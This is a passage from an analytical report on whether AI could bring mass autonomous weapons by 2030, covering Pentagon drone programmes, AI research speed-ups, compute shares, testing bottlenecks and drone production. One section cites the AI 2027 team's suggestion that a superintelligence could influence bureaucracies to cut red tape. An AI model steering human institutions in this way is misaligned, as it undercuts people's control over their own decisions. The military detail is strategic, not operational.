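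He does not estimate how many years each barrier adds, so his paper supports a general expectation of delay more than any particular date. The eight barriers also overlap, and a determined government could lower several at once, so they are not eight separate chances of failure.

Steckler's view is also compatible with very large numbers of drones. The US Army's SkyFoundry programme aims to make and buy millions of them within two to three years. If the technical problems persist, he thinks the result may be many cheap drones under human control and far fewer large autonomous ones.

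### Replicator

In 2023 the Biden administration launched Replicator, a programme to give American forces several thousand attritable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, which cost roughly $100,000 each, while most attritable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000.

Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a major reason for the shortfall. The programme had no budget of its own, which Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, had presented as a way to move faster without creating new bureaucracy. But the Army, Navy and other services supplied the money and made the Replicator team use their existing contracts. A committee from the services chose the aircraft, and some of the officers involved may have lacked the technical knowledge to choose well. Separate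 offices then managed the Switchblade aircraft and its munition.

Bureaucracy was one of several problems. American industry had little capacity to make drones, and the Switchblade's early tests had not prepared it for the jamming in Ukraine. The Pentagon also gave units no new doctrine for using what they received.

The Pentagon's Replicator program missed a fairly modest goal despite support from near the top of the department, which is strong evidence against taking official goals at face value. It probably fell further short on autonomous weapons than the total number of systems suggests, because early Switchblade drones attacked only targets that a person had selected.

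The next programme will face somewhat different obstacles, because the Pentagon has since given single offices control over whole groups of weapons and abolished its slow process for approving requirements. These changes may help, but a single office has run the F-35 fighter programme since 2001, and it has still had more than a decade of delays. Abolishing the old process also removed a way to tell companies what the military needed. The Pentagon has also lost about 8 per cent of its civilian staff, including people who knew how to buy weapons.

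### Apaches and Shadows

The Army's pairing of Apache attack helicopters with Shadow drones began with a success in Iraq in 2006, where a task force flew Apaches alongside drones and kept changing its equipment and methods as it learned. The colonel who commanded the aviation brigade said missions succeeded 80 per cent of the time when the aircraft worked alone and up to 95 per cent when they worked together.

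In 2014 the Army began to put Apache helicopters and Shadow drones under one command. It was retiring its old scout helicopters and chose the Shadow as a temporary replacement because soldiers already knew it and an Apache pilot could take control of it from the cockpit. The drone would find and mark targets while the Apache fired from behind cover.

The Shadow was a poor match for the job. It took a long time to launch and couldn't fly in some of the wind and rain that an Apache could handle. Apache crews were already busy, and the drone's poor cockpit controls added to their work. Infantry units had valued the Shadow for surveillance, but a former operator told Steckler that aviation units saw it as "just a liability". Some of those units left their Shadows at home when they deployed to combat.

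The Army nevertheless continued the programme until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2021, Steckler's own squadron won an award as the top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing. In 2024, months after announcing that it would end the programme, the Army was still publishing papers that praised it.

Steckler blames a culture that promotes people who persist and report success, and gives junior leaders few ways to say that something isn't working. He also thinks senior officers were protecting helicopters. In 2016 the general in charge of the Army's aviation centre warned that if the drone force grew too large, "you start taking away from manned platforms". Steckler's account is valuable because he saw the programme from inside, but for the same reason it isn't neutral.

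The Shadow was an ageing drone in a role it was never built for, so a better drone might have succeeded. The case is more useful as evidence of how slow an army can be to act on what it learns. The crews knew within a few years that the pairing did not work, but the army took about a decade to act.

### LUCAS

The best American counterexample is LUCAS, a copy of the Iranian Shahed drone. The United States first used it in combat, against Iran, less than a year after the manufacturer, SpektreWorks, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025. SpektreWorks may have as few as 15 employees. Horowitz and Kahn say copying the design took 18 months, which presumably includes work before the contract.

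LUCAS shows that the Pentagon can move from contract to combat in months when a weapon is simple and a small company is free to build it. LUCAS went through a programme created in 2022 to speed up purchases, so the Pentagon did not have to abolish its whole purchasing system first.

Steckler says it is unclear how far SpektreWorks could increase production of LUCAS. If each one costs about as much as a Shahed, $30 million would buy between 600 and 1,500, even with nothing spent on development, which is not obviously more than Replicator delivered. The company also had a proven design to copy, and the Shahed does not need to choose targets. A weapon that chose its own targets would need more testing and new rules on when it could fire.

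### Can AI speed up its own adoption?

In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI 2027 team replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that the boldest adopters determine how fast AI spreads, so it matters little if a cautious hospital waits. It cites a study which found that 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their employer having decided to adopt it. The team expects AI to have most of its effect through AI companies, governments and armed forces.

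Steckler studied only the American military, but autonomous weapons could become common because China, Russia or Ukraine adopted them first. If Ding and Dafoe are right that civilian industry determines which armies benefit from AI, China may be much better placed than the United States, because Chinese drones make up over 80 per cent of the global market.

The comparison with doctors is less convincing, because a doctor can open ChatGPT without permission but a soldier can't decide alone to start using a new missile. Small drones are somewhere in between. A 13-person unit in the US Army's 25th Infantry Division builds and tests its own drones, but arming a whole force still takes budgets, training and orders from above.

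The team's more important claim is that AI could remove obstacles to its own use. Electricity could power a factory that made electric motors, but it couldn't tell the owner how to rearrange the building, as a sufficiently capable AI could. The team also thinks self-driving cars have progressed slowly because today's AI needs so much data to learn, whereas a teenager can learn to drive in a few months. They suggest that a superintelligence could even influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. They concede that adoption faces more barriers in industry, especially where it requires robots and refitted factories.

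None of the historical cases includes a technology that could do this, so history can't rule it out. The effect depends on how much of the delay comes from work that AI can do. If adoption normally takes T years, AI can speed up a share p of that time by a factor of s, and the steps happen one after another, then:

time with AI = T × (1 − p + p/s)

Suppose adoption would normally take ten years and AI does its share of the work ten times faster. These figures are only for illustration.

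| Share of the time that AI can speed up | Years with AI's help | Years if AI's share took no time |
|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | 6.4 | 6 |
| 60 per cent | 4.6 | 4 |
| 80 per cent | 2.8 | 2 |

With just over four years left before the end of 2030, a tenfold speed-up would meet the deadline only in the 80 per cent case, and only if the process began by early 2028. Making the AI more capable helps less and less, because people still have to do the rest of the work.

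Replicator's problems look fairly easy for AI to reduce. It could prepare contracts, compare aircraft and keep two offices informed of each other's work. The Apache–Shadow programme's problems are harder. An AI adviser could have warned that the Shadow launched too slowly, but the crews already knew that. Someone with authority had to listen to them and admit that the programme had failed. If commanders wanted to read honest reports from thousands of soldiers, AI could help collect them.

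Recent experience supports both sides. According to an American official, computer vision raised the number of targets Maven could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and adding the language model Claude raised it to 5,000. The more general AI made an existing system much easier to use. But in 2024, while the US Navy was fighting the Houthis off Yemen, a warship captain postponed an AI software update because he was unsure about relying on it in combat.

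Forecasters who expect fast adoption can also argue that fear would make commanders accept what they would normally refuse. Ukraine's leaders at first resisted small piloted drones, then changed their minds when they faced losing more territory. In *AI 2027*, warnings about China have the same effect before any war begins. That is possible, and the Pentagon already describes AI as a race, but the fear would have to come early. If governments recognised the threat only in the autumn of 2029, they would have about 15 months until the end of 2030, which is how long Ukraine waited for its first F-16.

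## Whether compute and research speed turn into working weapons

The fast forecasts assume that AI will speed up AI research and that faster research will soon produce better weapons. Evidence is growing that AI already helps with AI research, though most of it comes from companies that sell AI. Much less evidence connects faster research to better weapons, which have to pass physical tests and then work despite smoke and jamming, using a small onboard computer.

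### How much AI speeds up AI research

*AI 2027* bases its starting date on growth in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, which METR can no longer measure well. METR said in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. METR's tasks might now be too short to show whether the length AI can complete has begun to double faster, as *AI 2027*'s forecast requires.

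AI companies also publish figures about themselves, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper by economists and AI researchers, includes several of them. Anthropic's staff estimated in April 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. Each of its engineers added roughly eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for its 2025 models. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power spent on AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

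These figures don't measure the AI research multiplier, because more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress and OpenAI's figure measures the company's inputs, not its output. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers gave a lower range of 1.4 to 2 times, and a 2025 experiment by Becker and colleagues found that AI made experienced programmers less productive.

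If AI had doubled the speed of AI progress, test scores should show it. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, shows no sustained doubling since AI coding agents appeared in early 2025. The best score rose about 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026, according to Epoch AI. Progress did speed up by about 90 per cent in spring 2024, but that was before companies had coding agents. AI could still be contributing a lot if other sources of progress are slowing down.

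Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether AI's help could make progress self-sustaining, so that it would keep accelerating even if companies added no researchers or computing power. Research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that 1 per cent more effort brings 1 per cent more efficiency. One per cent more efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index, if better algorithms help as much as extra computing power does. For an extra index point to produce at least one more, it must therefore raise research effort by a fraction r such that:

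1 × r × 6.5 > 1, so r > 0.15

Each point seems to add less than 15 per cent to engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. If newer models make engineers four times as productive, each point has added about 9 per cent (1.09 to the 16th power is about 4). At that rate, a one-point gain leads to a second gain of a little over half a point, then a third of about a third of a point, and the effect fades. With the 1.4 to 2 times from METR's survey, each point would have added only 2 to 4 per cent.

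This result is fragile. The paper cites one estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that is right and research effort still only triples, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and the estimate by Anthropic's staff would put the loop just past it. Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point is rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

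*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that progress can be very fast even when a self-improvement loop fades, and that self-amplification can begin before progress visibly accelerates. When organisations share improvements, the whole field can become self-amplifying even if no single company is, so the benefit might not stay with one company or country.

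The effect on weapons also depends on which abilities improve. Cunningham and colleagues think progress is most likely to accelerate in work that a computer can check quickly, such as programming and mathematics, and to be slower in messier fields. Recognising a camouflaged vehicle in the rain is one of the messier tasks. However, they also think an AI with narrow research skills might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help drones a great deal.

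### American and Chinese computing power

*AI 2027* puts American companies' share of the world's AI computing power in August 2027 at 70 per cent and China's at 10 per cent. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that the split is already similar, with 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 ending up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips that China makes itself.

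Other estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing capacity run from 5 to 15 per cent because they count different things. Epoch AI gets just over 5 per cent by counting the chips Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled ones. It also estimated that in May 2025 China had 15 per cent of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters, and the United States about three-quarters. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at around 11 per cent, measured by electrical power, and assumes it will rise to about 15 per cent by 2031.

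Smuggling is the largest uncertainty in estimates of China's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's total, which implies a total of about two million. That is about 12 per cent of the 17.1 million Stanford HAI (2026) gives for the world, so the estimates are reasonably consistent.

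China would struggle to keep its share of AI computing power with its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

The scenario differs more from the present in how much computing power one company controls. OpenBrain has 20 per cent of the world total even before the American projects merge. In reality, Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that most of the total was not going to the leading AI developers. Epoch AI thinks those developers may take a much larger share within a few years. After that, their computing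 power could grow only as fast as the world makes chips, unless spending, already close to $1 trillion a year, rose sharply.

CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) reports that chip production now limits how fast companies can add computing power, and that new factories take years to build. A shortage would slow research as well as the training of new models, because experiments use so many chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing power went to experiments in 2024.

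The American share of computing power is about seven times the Chinese one, but AI doesn't improve in proportion to computing power. Using the relationship from Cunningham and colleagues, the American lead is about 13 points on the index, or just under a year of progress at the recent rate. This assumes that both countries have equally good algorithms and spend the same share of their chips on their best model. A lead of that size is close to the upper end of the three-to-nine-month gap between OpenBrain and its competitors.

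Nobody knows how much advantage a year's lead would give in military research. Pruet and colleagues ask whether a country with ten times its rival's AI computing power could make scientific discoveries at a decisively faster pace, and leave the question open. They report very few measurements of how much AI speeds up science. Microsoft's chief executive wants to compress 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that AI could slow science by making good predictions from wrong theories, leading researchers to keep those theories longer.

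### Why faster design saves less time than it seems

Suppose a weapon takes five years to develop, and half of that time goes on design. The rest goes on building prototypes, testing them and preparing production. The arithmetic is the same as for adoption. If AI speeds up a share f of the programme by a factor of m, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/m)

Suppose design takes 30 months of a five-year programme, and AI makes it 50 times faster without speeding up the rest. Design then takes 18 days, but the programme still takes about 2.55 years, an overall speed-up of 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/50), or 1.96. Making AI another thousand times faster could save at most those 18 days.

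| Share of the programme that AI can speed up | Years if AI does it 5 times faster | Years if 50 times faster | Years if instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 3.0 | 2.55 | 2.5 |
| 80 per cent | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 95 per cent | 1.2 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

If superintelligence arrived at the end of 2028 and a five-year programme started then, the programme could finish by the end of 2030 only if AI could speed up at least 60 per cent of the work. The large multipliers in *AI 2027* don't apply to wind tunnels or test ranges.

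The formula assumes that the steps follow one another and that faster design does not shorten the other steps. But a good designer could shorten them by choosing parts that factories already make, or a layout that needs fewer prototypes. Engineers can also start production while testing continues, at the risk of engine failures like those that plagued the B-29. And simple drones such as LUCAS take far less than five years. The formula is therefore strongest as an argument against fast development of new aircraft, missiles and sensors, and weakest for small changes to a drone that already works.

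### The fast-takeoff dilemma

Testing is also central to a broader argument against fast takeoff. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) argues that superintelligence has little to speed up if the remaining problems are easy, because ordinary researchers will solve them soon anyway. On this argument, superintelligence helps much more with hard problems because it wastes less time on bad ideas, but somebody still has to test the good ones, and it can't shorten tests in the physical world.

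Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, illustrates the dilemma by simulating a superintelligent researcher and an ordinary one, each of whom repeatedly picks an idea and tests it. The superintelligent researcher deliberately picks the best available idea 90 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for the ordinary one, and both otherwise pick at random. A test takes equally long for both.

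| Problem | Time for the ordinary researcher | Time for superintelligence | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: most of the knowledge exists and there are no added dead ends | 22 | 12 | 1.8x |
| Hard: the same, with three dead ends for each real possibility | 98 | 13 | 7.5x |
| Physical: little knowledge, nine dead ends for each real possibility, and tests that take 100 times as long | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9x |

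The speed-up has a ceiling. If a share r of the available ideas would work, a researcher who picks deliberately with probability b has this chance of choosing a good one:

b + (1 − b) × r

When almost no ideas work (r is close to zero), superintelligence's advantage approaches 0.9 / 0.1, or nine times. That ceiling depends on the numbers Luuk chose. When he gives the weaker researcher a score of 0.009, the ceiling rises to 100 times and the measured speed-up in the physical case to 55 times. He presents the simulation as an illustration, not a model of real AI systems.

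The dilemma also matters much less for military forecasts than for the takeoffs Luuk has in mind, which last from minutes to a couple of weeks. If each test took a month, superintelligence would solve the hard problem in about 13 months, while the ordinary researcher would need about eight years. Thirteen months is far too slow for a takeoff in days, but a lead of about seven years would be enormous in an arms race.

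The best reply to Luuk is that a superintelligence could test thousands of designs in simulation, build only the most promising and try many of those at once in automated laboratories. It might also invent better instruments. Luuk accepts that purely digital work can go very fast, and that his simulation leaves out instruments that would shorten later tests. But he answers that running more tests at once doesn't make any single test shorter, and that some tests have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

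Parallel testing also reduces the advantage of better AI, because a country that can test 100 designs at once doesn't need to predict which will work. An industrial power with many test ranges and mediocre AI could therefore keep up surprisingly well. Parallel testing makes rapid weapons development more plausible, but it also makes it less likely that only the leader in AI will achieve it.

Testing delays some weapons more than others. Small drones are cheap to crash, and much of what needs improving is software. In Ukraine, developers can test drones in combat. A new stealth material or submarine detector takes far longer to test. Waiting for approval can also slow a more capable AI proportionally more than a less capable one. When Luuk added mandatory waits for permission to the digital version of his simulation, the superintelligent researcher took five times as long as before and the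 ordinary one only 1.6 times as long, because the superintelligence had been wasting so little time.

### What a small drone can carry

A company can train a vision model on thousands of chips in a data centre, but the drone has to run it on one small processor. Steckler reports that the best object-detection models for such devices perform roughly 30 per cent worse than the laboratory versions. They are fairly good at finding familiar types of military equipment, but less good at telling a working tank from a destroyed one, or a soldier from a civilian. Models that reason in language about images might do better, but on a drone they are much too slow for battle, and developers have mostly shown them in simulations and demonstrations.

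More sensors would help, especially for navigating without satellite signals, but they add weight and use power. A large aircraft can carry several kinds of sensor and the computers to combine their data. The small, expendable drones that dominate the war in Ukraine can't, and a drone big enough to do so would cost more. A forecast of a few thousand capable autonomous aircraft by 2030 therefore depends on solving fewer technical problems than a forecast of millions of cheap drones that choose their own targets.

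Onboard processors are improving, and engineers can use a large model to train a smaller one, so some progress in data centres will reach drones, probably on both sides. Investigators have found Nvidia's small Jetson processors in Russian as well as Ukrainian drones, although Russia has to buy them through unofficial channels. The American advantage in computing power is therefore much greater in data centres than on the battlefield.

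### Data and deception

The driverless-taxi company Waymo has over 500,000 hours of driving data from the places where its cars will operate. Its cars can carry bulky sensors and large batteries, and nobody is trying to fool them. Waymo still pays people to give the cars remote advice in situations the software can't resolve. Steckler infers that reliability will be harder to achieve in combat, though he notes that civilian cars may have to meet stricter safety rules.

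Armed forces lack data like Waymo's for places where they have not yet fought. An Army official in charge of an AI programme said in 2024 that the service's data was in "pretty tough shape", scattered and unlabelled, and the US Navy keeps a tiny fraction of what its warships record. High-flying drones can compare what they see with satellite images, but low-flying drones have no equivalent images to compare against. Fixing one fault can also cause another. When researchers trained driverless cars on crash data, the cars swerved so violently to avoid accidents that they had more of them.

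An enemy will also try to make the data misleading. US Marines once got past an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. Russia and Ukraine use inflatable weapons, fake bunkers and cloaks that hide body heat, and China is reportedly training soldiers to corrupt an opponent's data. As drones got better at finding vehicles, Russian troops began to carry supplies on donkeys and horses, according to CSIS. A model trained to recognise trucks would need new examples, and by the time it had them the enemy might have changed tactics again.

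Better AI could reduce these problems by learning from fewer examples, but current methods need many, and faster research in a data centre doesn't provide them. For now, an army at war is better placed to collect them than a richer army at peace.

### What AI guidance has already achieved

Despite these limits, fairly simple AI has made drones much more effective. Steckler cites a March 2025 CSIS report which found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones that reached their targets from about 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs to launch six or seven drones to get one to its target without the AI, and one or two with it.

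The improvement is also cheap. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells guidance modules for about $300 each. If a drone costs $1,000, for illustration, each one that reaches its target costs about $6,700 without the module and about $1,700 with it. For an army whose drones perform this badly, adding the module gets as many drones to their targets as building five times as many without it.

However, a drone that reaches its target may not destroy it, and Steckler notes that the precision of these strikes remains low. The comparison also comes from one war, where jamming stopped many of the drones without AI. The drones with AI were only semi-autonomous, since people still selected the targets.

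This supports the forecasters who think present-day AI is enough for mass drone warfare. It also suggests that further gains in guidance will be smaller, because perfect navigation would raise the share of drones that arrive from 75 to 100 per cent, an increase of only a third. A much larger gain would have to come from needing fewer people to operate each system, since every unmanned system in Ukraine needs at least one pilot and many need a crew.

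Swarming could provide that gain by letting one person direct many drones, but it is still at an early stage. Pilots still control existing swarms, and jamming can break the links between the drones. In January 2026 the chief executive of The Fourth Law, a company that sells drone autonomy, called the state of swarming "overstated". Drones that find targets individually could arrive sooner, but they would have to recognise those targets reliably on the same small processors.

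## Whether factories can build the weapons by 2030

Factories already make small drones by the million, without robot workers or superintelligence. Most of these drones have human pilots, though, and their makers depend on Chinese parts. Huge numbers by 2030 are therefore easy to believe for cheap drones in general, but harder to believe for the American military, which is trying to stop using Chinese parts, and for larger, more autonomous weapons.

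### What four countries produce

Ukraine deploys roughly 9,000 drones a day, according to Steckler, or about 3.3 million a year, but it makes considerably more. *Pentagon says US industry still years from matching Ukraine's wartime output* (Stone, 2026) reports that Travis Metz, who runs the Pentagon's main programme for buying small drones, expected Ukraine to make six to seven million remotely piloted first-person-view (FPV) attack drones in 2026. AviationPros' *US Starts at 'Basically Zero' in Building Cheap Military Drones* gives Zelensky's total for the year as 10 million, which presumably includes other kinds of drone.

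The Russian figure of 7.3 million comes from Ukrainian intelligence. It equals exactly 20,000 a day, so it is probably a rough daily estimate multiplied by 365.

The choice of figure matters even more for China. Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that China could quickly raise production to 500,000 drones a month in a crisis. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson, 2026) gives 8 to 15 million drones as the expected output of Chinese manufacturers this year, but that range appears to include consumer drones.

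| Country | Number of drones | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 3.3 million a year | Drones deployed, at 9,000 a day |
| Ukraine | 6–7 million in 2026 | FPV attack drones, as forecast by Metz |
| Ukraine | 10 million in 2026 | Drones of unspecified types, according to Zelensky |
| Russia | 7.3 million in 2026 | Small expendable drones, as estimated by Ukraine |
| China | 6 million a year | Possible output at 500,000 a month |
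| China | 8–15 million in 2026 | Expected output, apparently including consumer drones |
| United States | 250,000 by the end of 2027 | Total purchases under one Pentagon programme |

One million drones a year is about 2,740 a day, and Ukraine would use up a million in 16 weeks. A forecast that some country will make a million drones a year by 2030 has therefore already come true, if it counts drones of every kind. None of these totals shows how many drones can select their own targets. The share that can is probably small, because Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and is still recruiting.

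### What the Pentagon has ordered and received

The Drone Dominance programme, which Hegseth launched in July 2025, has a budget of about $1.1 billion. In each of its four main competitions, called Gauntlets, military operators test companies' drones and the best performers win orders. The U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* describes the original plan, in which orders would rise from 30,000 drones in the first round to 150,000 in the last while the price per drone fell from $5,000 to $2,300. Metz's more recent goal is about 250,000 drones by the end of 2027.

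The first competition began at Fort Benning, Georgia, on 18 February 2026 and ended in early March, according to DroneXL (2026). SkyFall, a Ukrainian producer working with the British company Skycutter, won with 99.3 points out of 100, more than ten points ahead of the runner-up. The contest took account of production speed and ease of use.

The winners of the Drone Dominance programme's Gauntlet 1 were supposed to deliver half their drones within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. By 25 August, more than five months in, they had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 drones listed on the programme's public tracker, according to *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026). Only three of the 11 companies had finished, and some drones, including all of Skycutter's, were still awaiting inspection. The deliveries amounted to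 60 per cent of the tracker's total, but 45 per cent of the 30,000 drones that the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) says were ordered.

Ukraine would use up the 13,440 drones in a day and a half. American production is higher than this figure, because the Pentagon also buys drones through other programmes. Teal Drones, a company in Utah, says it makes 2,000 FPV drones a month.

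Designs are improving faster than deliveries. In the first competition, only 24 per cent of drones flew 10 kilometres. In the second, in August, all 11 models that operators tested at long range flew 15 kilometres (Harper 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). One American company developed a prototype bomber drone in two and a half weeks for an additional round in November (Shephard, *Pentagon’s bomber UAV trials test how fast industry can respond*). Using AI to design such drones even faster would save very little time.

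The first round's deliveries averaged about 2,500 drones a month. For American output to reach a million a year, or about 83,000 a month, by the end of 2030, that rate would have to double roughly every ten months. It would have to double every seven months to match the 500,000 a month that Metz gives for Ukraine.

The programme's own schedule is about that fast. If companies delivered the final order of 150,000 within six months, they would be making 25,000 a month, ten times the first round's pace. To reach a million a year, they would then have to slightly more than triple their output. Metz thinks getting from zero to 200,000 drones is much harder than expanding afterwards. He may be right, but deliveries in the first round missed their deadline even though that order was the smallest of the four.

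Money is less of an obstacle. A million drones at $2,300 each would cost $2.3 billion. The Pentagon's proposed budget for next year, which Congress still has to approve, includes roughly $17 billion to buy uncrewed systems.

Soldiers also have to learn to operate the drones. In September the Army said it had fielded 10,000 and was fielding another 30,000, enough for every squad, according to MeriTalk's *Army Moves to Equip Every Squad With Small Drones*. The official in charge said the Army still had work to do on training. Most of the drone and counter-drone systems sent to American forces in the Middle East in 2026 are for defence. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* counts more than 24,000 counter-drone systems and only about 1,300 attack drones.

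### What happened to SkyFoundry

The Army's SkyFoundry programme was more ambitious. The Army told Military Times (2025) that the goal was at least one million drones within two to three years, which means by November 2028 at the latest. Breaking Defense's *Army wants to buy one million drones* (2025) describes the often-quoted "millions" as a possible annual rate after that first million.

The Army's SkyFoundry plan was to turn depots and arsenals that had made tank parts and artillery shells into drone factories. Under the revised plan, the depots will concentrate on making parts. An Army official told Aerospace America that the service wanted production lines it could use for several kinds of equipment. A line that could make only one drone might be useless when the next weapon arrived.

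The depot at Tobyhanna, Pennsylvania, can make up to 500,000 motors a year, enough for 125,000 quadcopters at four motors each. Making a million quadcopters a year would take eight times as many motors. The Army may still buy a million drones from private companies, but it no longer plans to make huge numbers of them itself.

### Parts from China

In October 2025 an Army general said that 90 per cent of drone parts came from China and Taiwan, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Army Pushes 3D-Printed Drone Production Through SkyFoundry Network*. American rules increasingly exclude Chinese parts. Companies in the second Drone Dominance competition could not use Chinese motors or battery packs, and the Pentagon said in July that it ultimately wanted an entirely domestic supply chain for small drones.

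Roblin blames the late deliveries on a shortage of permitted parts, including motors, batteries, sensors and chips. But Metz estimated that the vast majority of drones in the first round probably contained Chinese motors. If so, motors were probably not the main shortage in that round, and later rounds may be harder because companies have to replace the Chinese motors too. Roblin also notes that officials expected shortages and hoped the orders would encourage companies to make more parts.

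New factories will help with some parts sooner than others. Global Ordnance, an American arms supplier, has signed an agreement with the battery maker Sparkz for drone battery packs, with production planned for 2027 (Singsit, 2026, *Global Ordnance and Sparkz target US drone battery production in 2027*). The Army plans a battery assembly line at a depot in Texas. Magnets for drone motors are more difficult because they are made from rare earths, which the United States relies on China to supply.

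Chips are also a problem, mainly the older-generation ones used for flight control, radios and sensors. Drones need many more of these than of the AI processors that some carry, and Steckler says China is on track to control the world market for the older chips. The United States and its allies dominate the market for the AI processors.

Makers of larger weapons face different shortages. Blue Water Autonomy, a startup that builds uncrewed ships, competes for Caterpillar engines with companies building AI data centres, which use the same engines in their generators. A faster AI boom could therefore delay some autonomous weapons.

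China has over 80 per cent of the worldwide drone market and 90 per cent of commercial sales in the United States, which supports both sides of the argument. Those who expect a rapid build-up see this as evidence that commercial factories can make drones in enormous numbers, and that at least one country could start making weapons on that scale without better AI. Ferguson considers China the most obvious beneficiary of AI-controlled drones, partly for this reason.

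Sceptics can reply that American companies lack the suppliers and experience to do the same. Ukraine expanded production using cheap Chinese parts and still depends on them, so its example doesn't show that American companies could catch up quickly. China's position therefore makes it more likely that the world will have huge numbers of drones by 2030, but less likely that an American lead in AI will become a lead in drones.

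### The cost of labour

One Ukrainian electronics manufacturer told Steckler that it pays its average worker $500 a month, about a tenth of what a comparable American earns. If, for example, a drone took ten hours to assemble and employees worked 160 hours a month, the labour for each drone would cost about $310 in the United States and $30 in Ukraine, a difference of only $280. The first Drone Dominance drones cost about $5,000 each, at least $4,000 more than most attritable drones in Ukraine. Most of that gap must come from other things, such as parts and small production runs.

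Steckler also quotes a manufacturer who says that building drones in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive" because of the limits on Chinese components. That can't be true of whole drones at these prices, because a $5,000 American drone would then cost only $50 to build elsewhere. Roblin, however, understates the gap when he writes that American prices are approaching those in Ukraine and Russia.

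The number of workers looks manageable too. If each drone takes ten hours to assemble, building 3.3 million a year would require about 17,000 full-time assemblers. Parts suppliers would need additional workers, though not always many. Tobyhanna's motor line, for example, needs only five to 15 operators.

### The Second World War precedent

*AI 2027* assumes that superintelligence could convert factories about five times faster than Americans did in the Second World War. American aircraft production rose sixteenfold from about 6,000 in 1940 to about 96,000 in 1944, doubling each year on average.

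Individual plants still took years to reach full output. Ford broke ground at Willow Run, its bomber plant in Michigan, in spring 1941. It completed its first B-24 there in autumn 1942 and reached its goal of a bomber an hour in 1944, about three years after breaking ground. At five times that speed, the process would take about seven months. If superintelligence arrived at the end of 2028, a plant that took seven months would have 17 months of full production before the end of 2030, while one that took three years would reach full output a year after that deadline.

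Willow Run was also a new building with new machinery, so it is weak evidence about how quickly an ordinary car factory could switch to an unfamiliar product. Car makers switched more easily to products they already partly knew how to make, such as army trucks.

| What helped in the 1940s | Does it hold now? |
|---|---|
| Government money and guaranteed orders | Partly: orders are growing, but from a very low base |
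| A ban on making civilian cars from February 1942 | No |
| Aircraft designs that already worked | Yes for cheap piloted drones, much less for autonomous ones |
| American-made parts and machine tools | No for many drone parts |
| Millions of unemployed workers in 1940 | Uncertain: AI might free many workers from desk jobs |

A war with China might bring the first two conditions back within months, but it would also cut off the supply of Chinese parts. The United States had more warning in the 1940s, because Britain, France and the US government began ordering more aircraft well before the attack on Pearl Harbor.

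Drone designs also change much faster than bomber designs did. Ford's heavy tooling worked best when the design stayed the same, and the Army sent many finished B-24s to other sites for modifications. A drone plant that took three years to perfect one model would risk making millions of outdated drones.

The US has struggled to expand shell production. The Army spent $469 million on an automated artillery plant in Mesquite, Texas, that was supposed to make 30,000 shells a month. Nearly two years later, the plant had not made one that met the specifications, according to O'Donnell's newsletter *The Real US Lesson From Ukraine Isn't the Drone*, which cites a report by the Pentagon's inspector general. The Army had let the contractor adapt machinery built for an older shell. National output had reached 36,000 shells a month by March 2026, while the goal was 100,000 by October 2025.

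One failed plant doesn't prove that the next will fail, and shells have to withstand far greater forces than small drones do. But the Army already knew how to make shells, and the plant's extensive automation did not make up for a poor choice of machinery.

### How much robots could help

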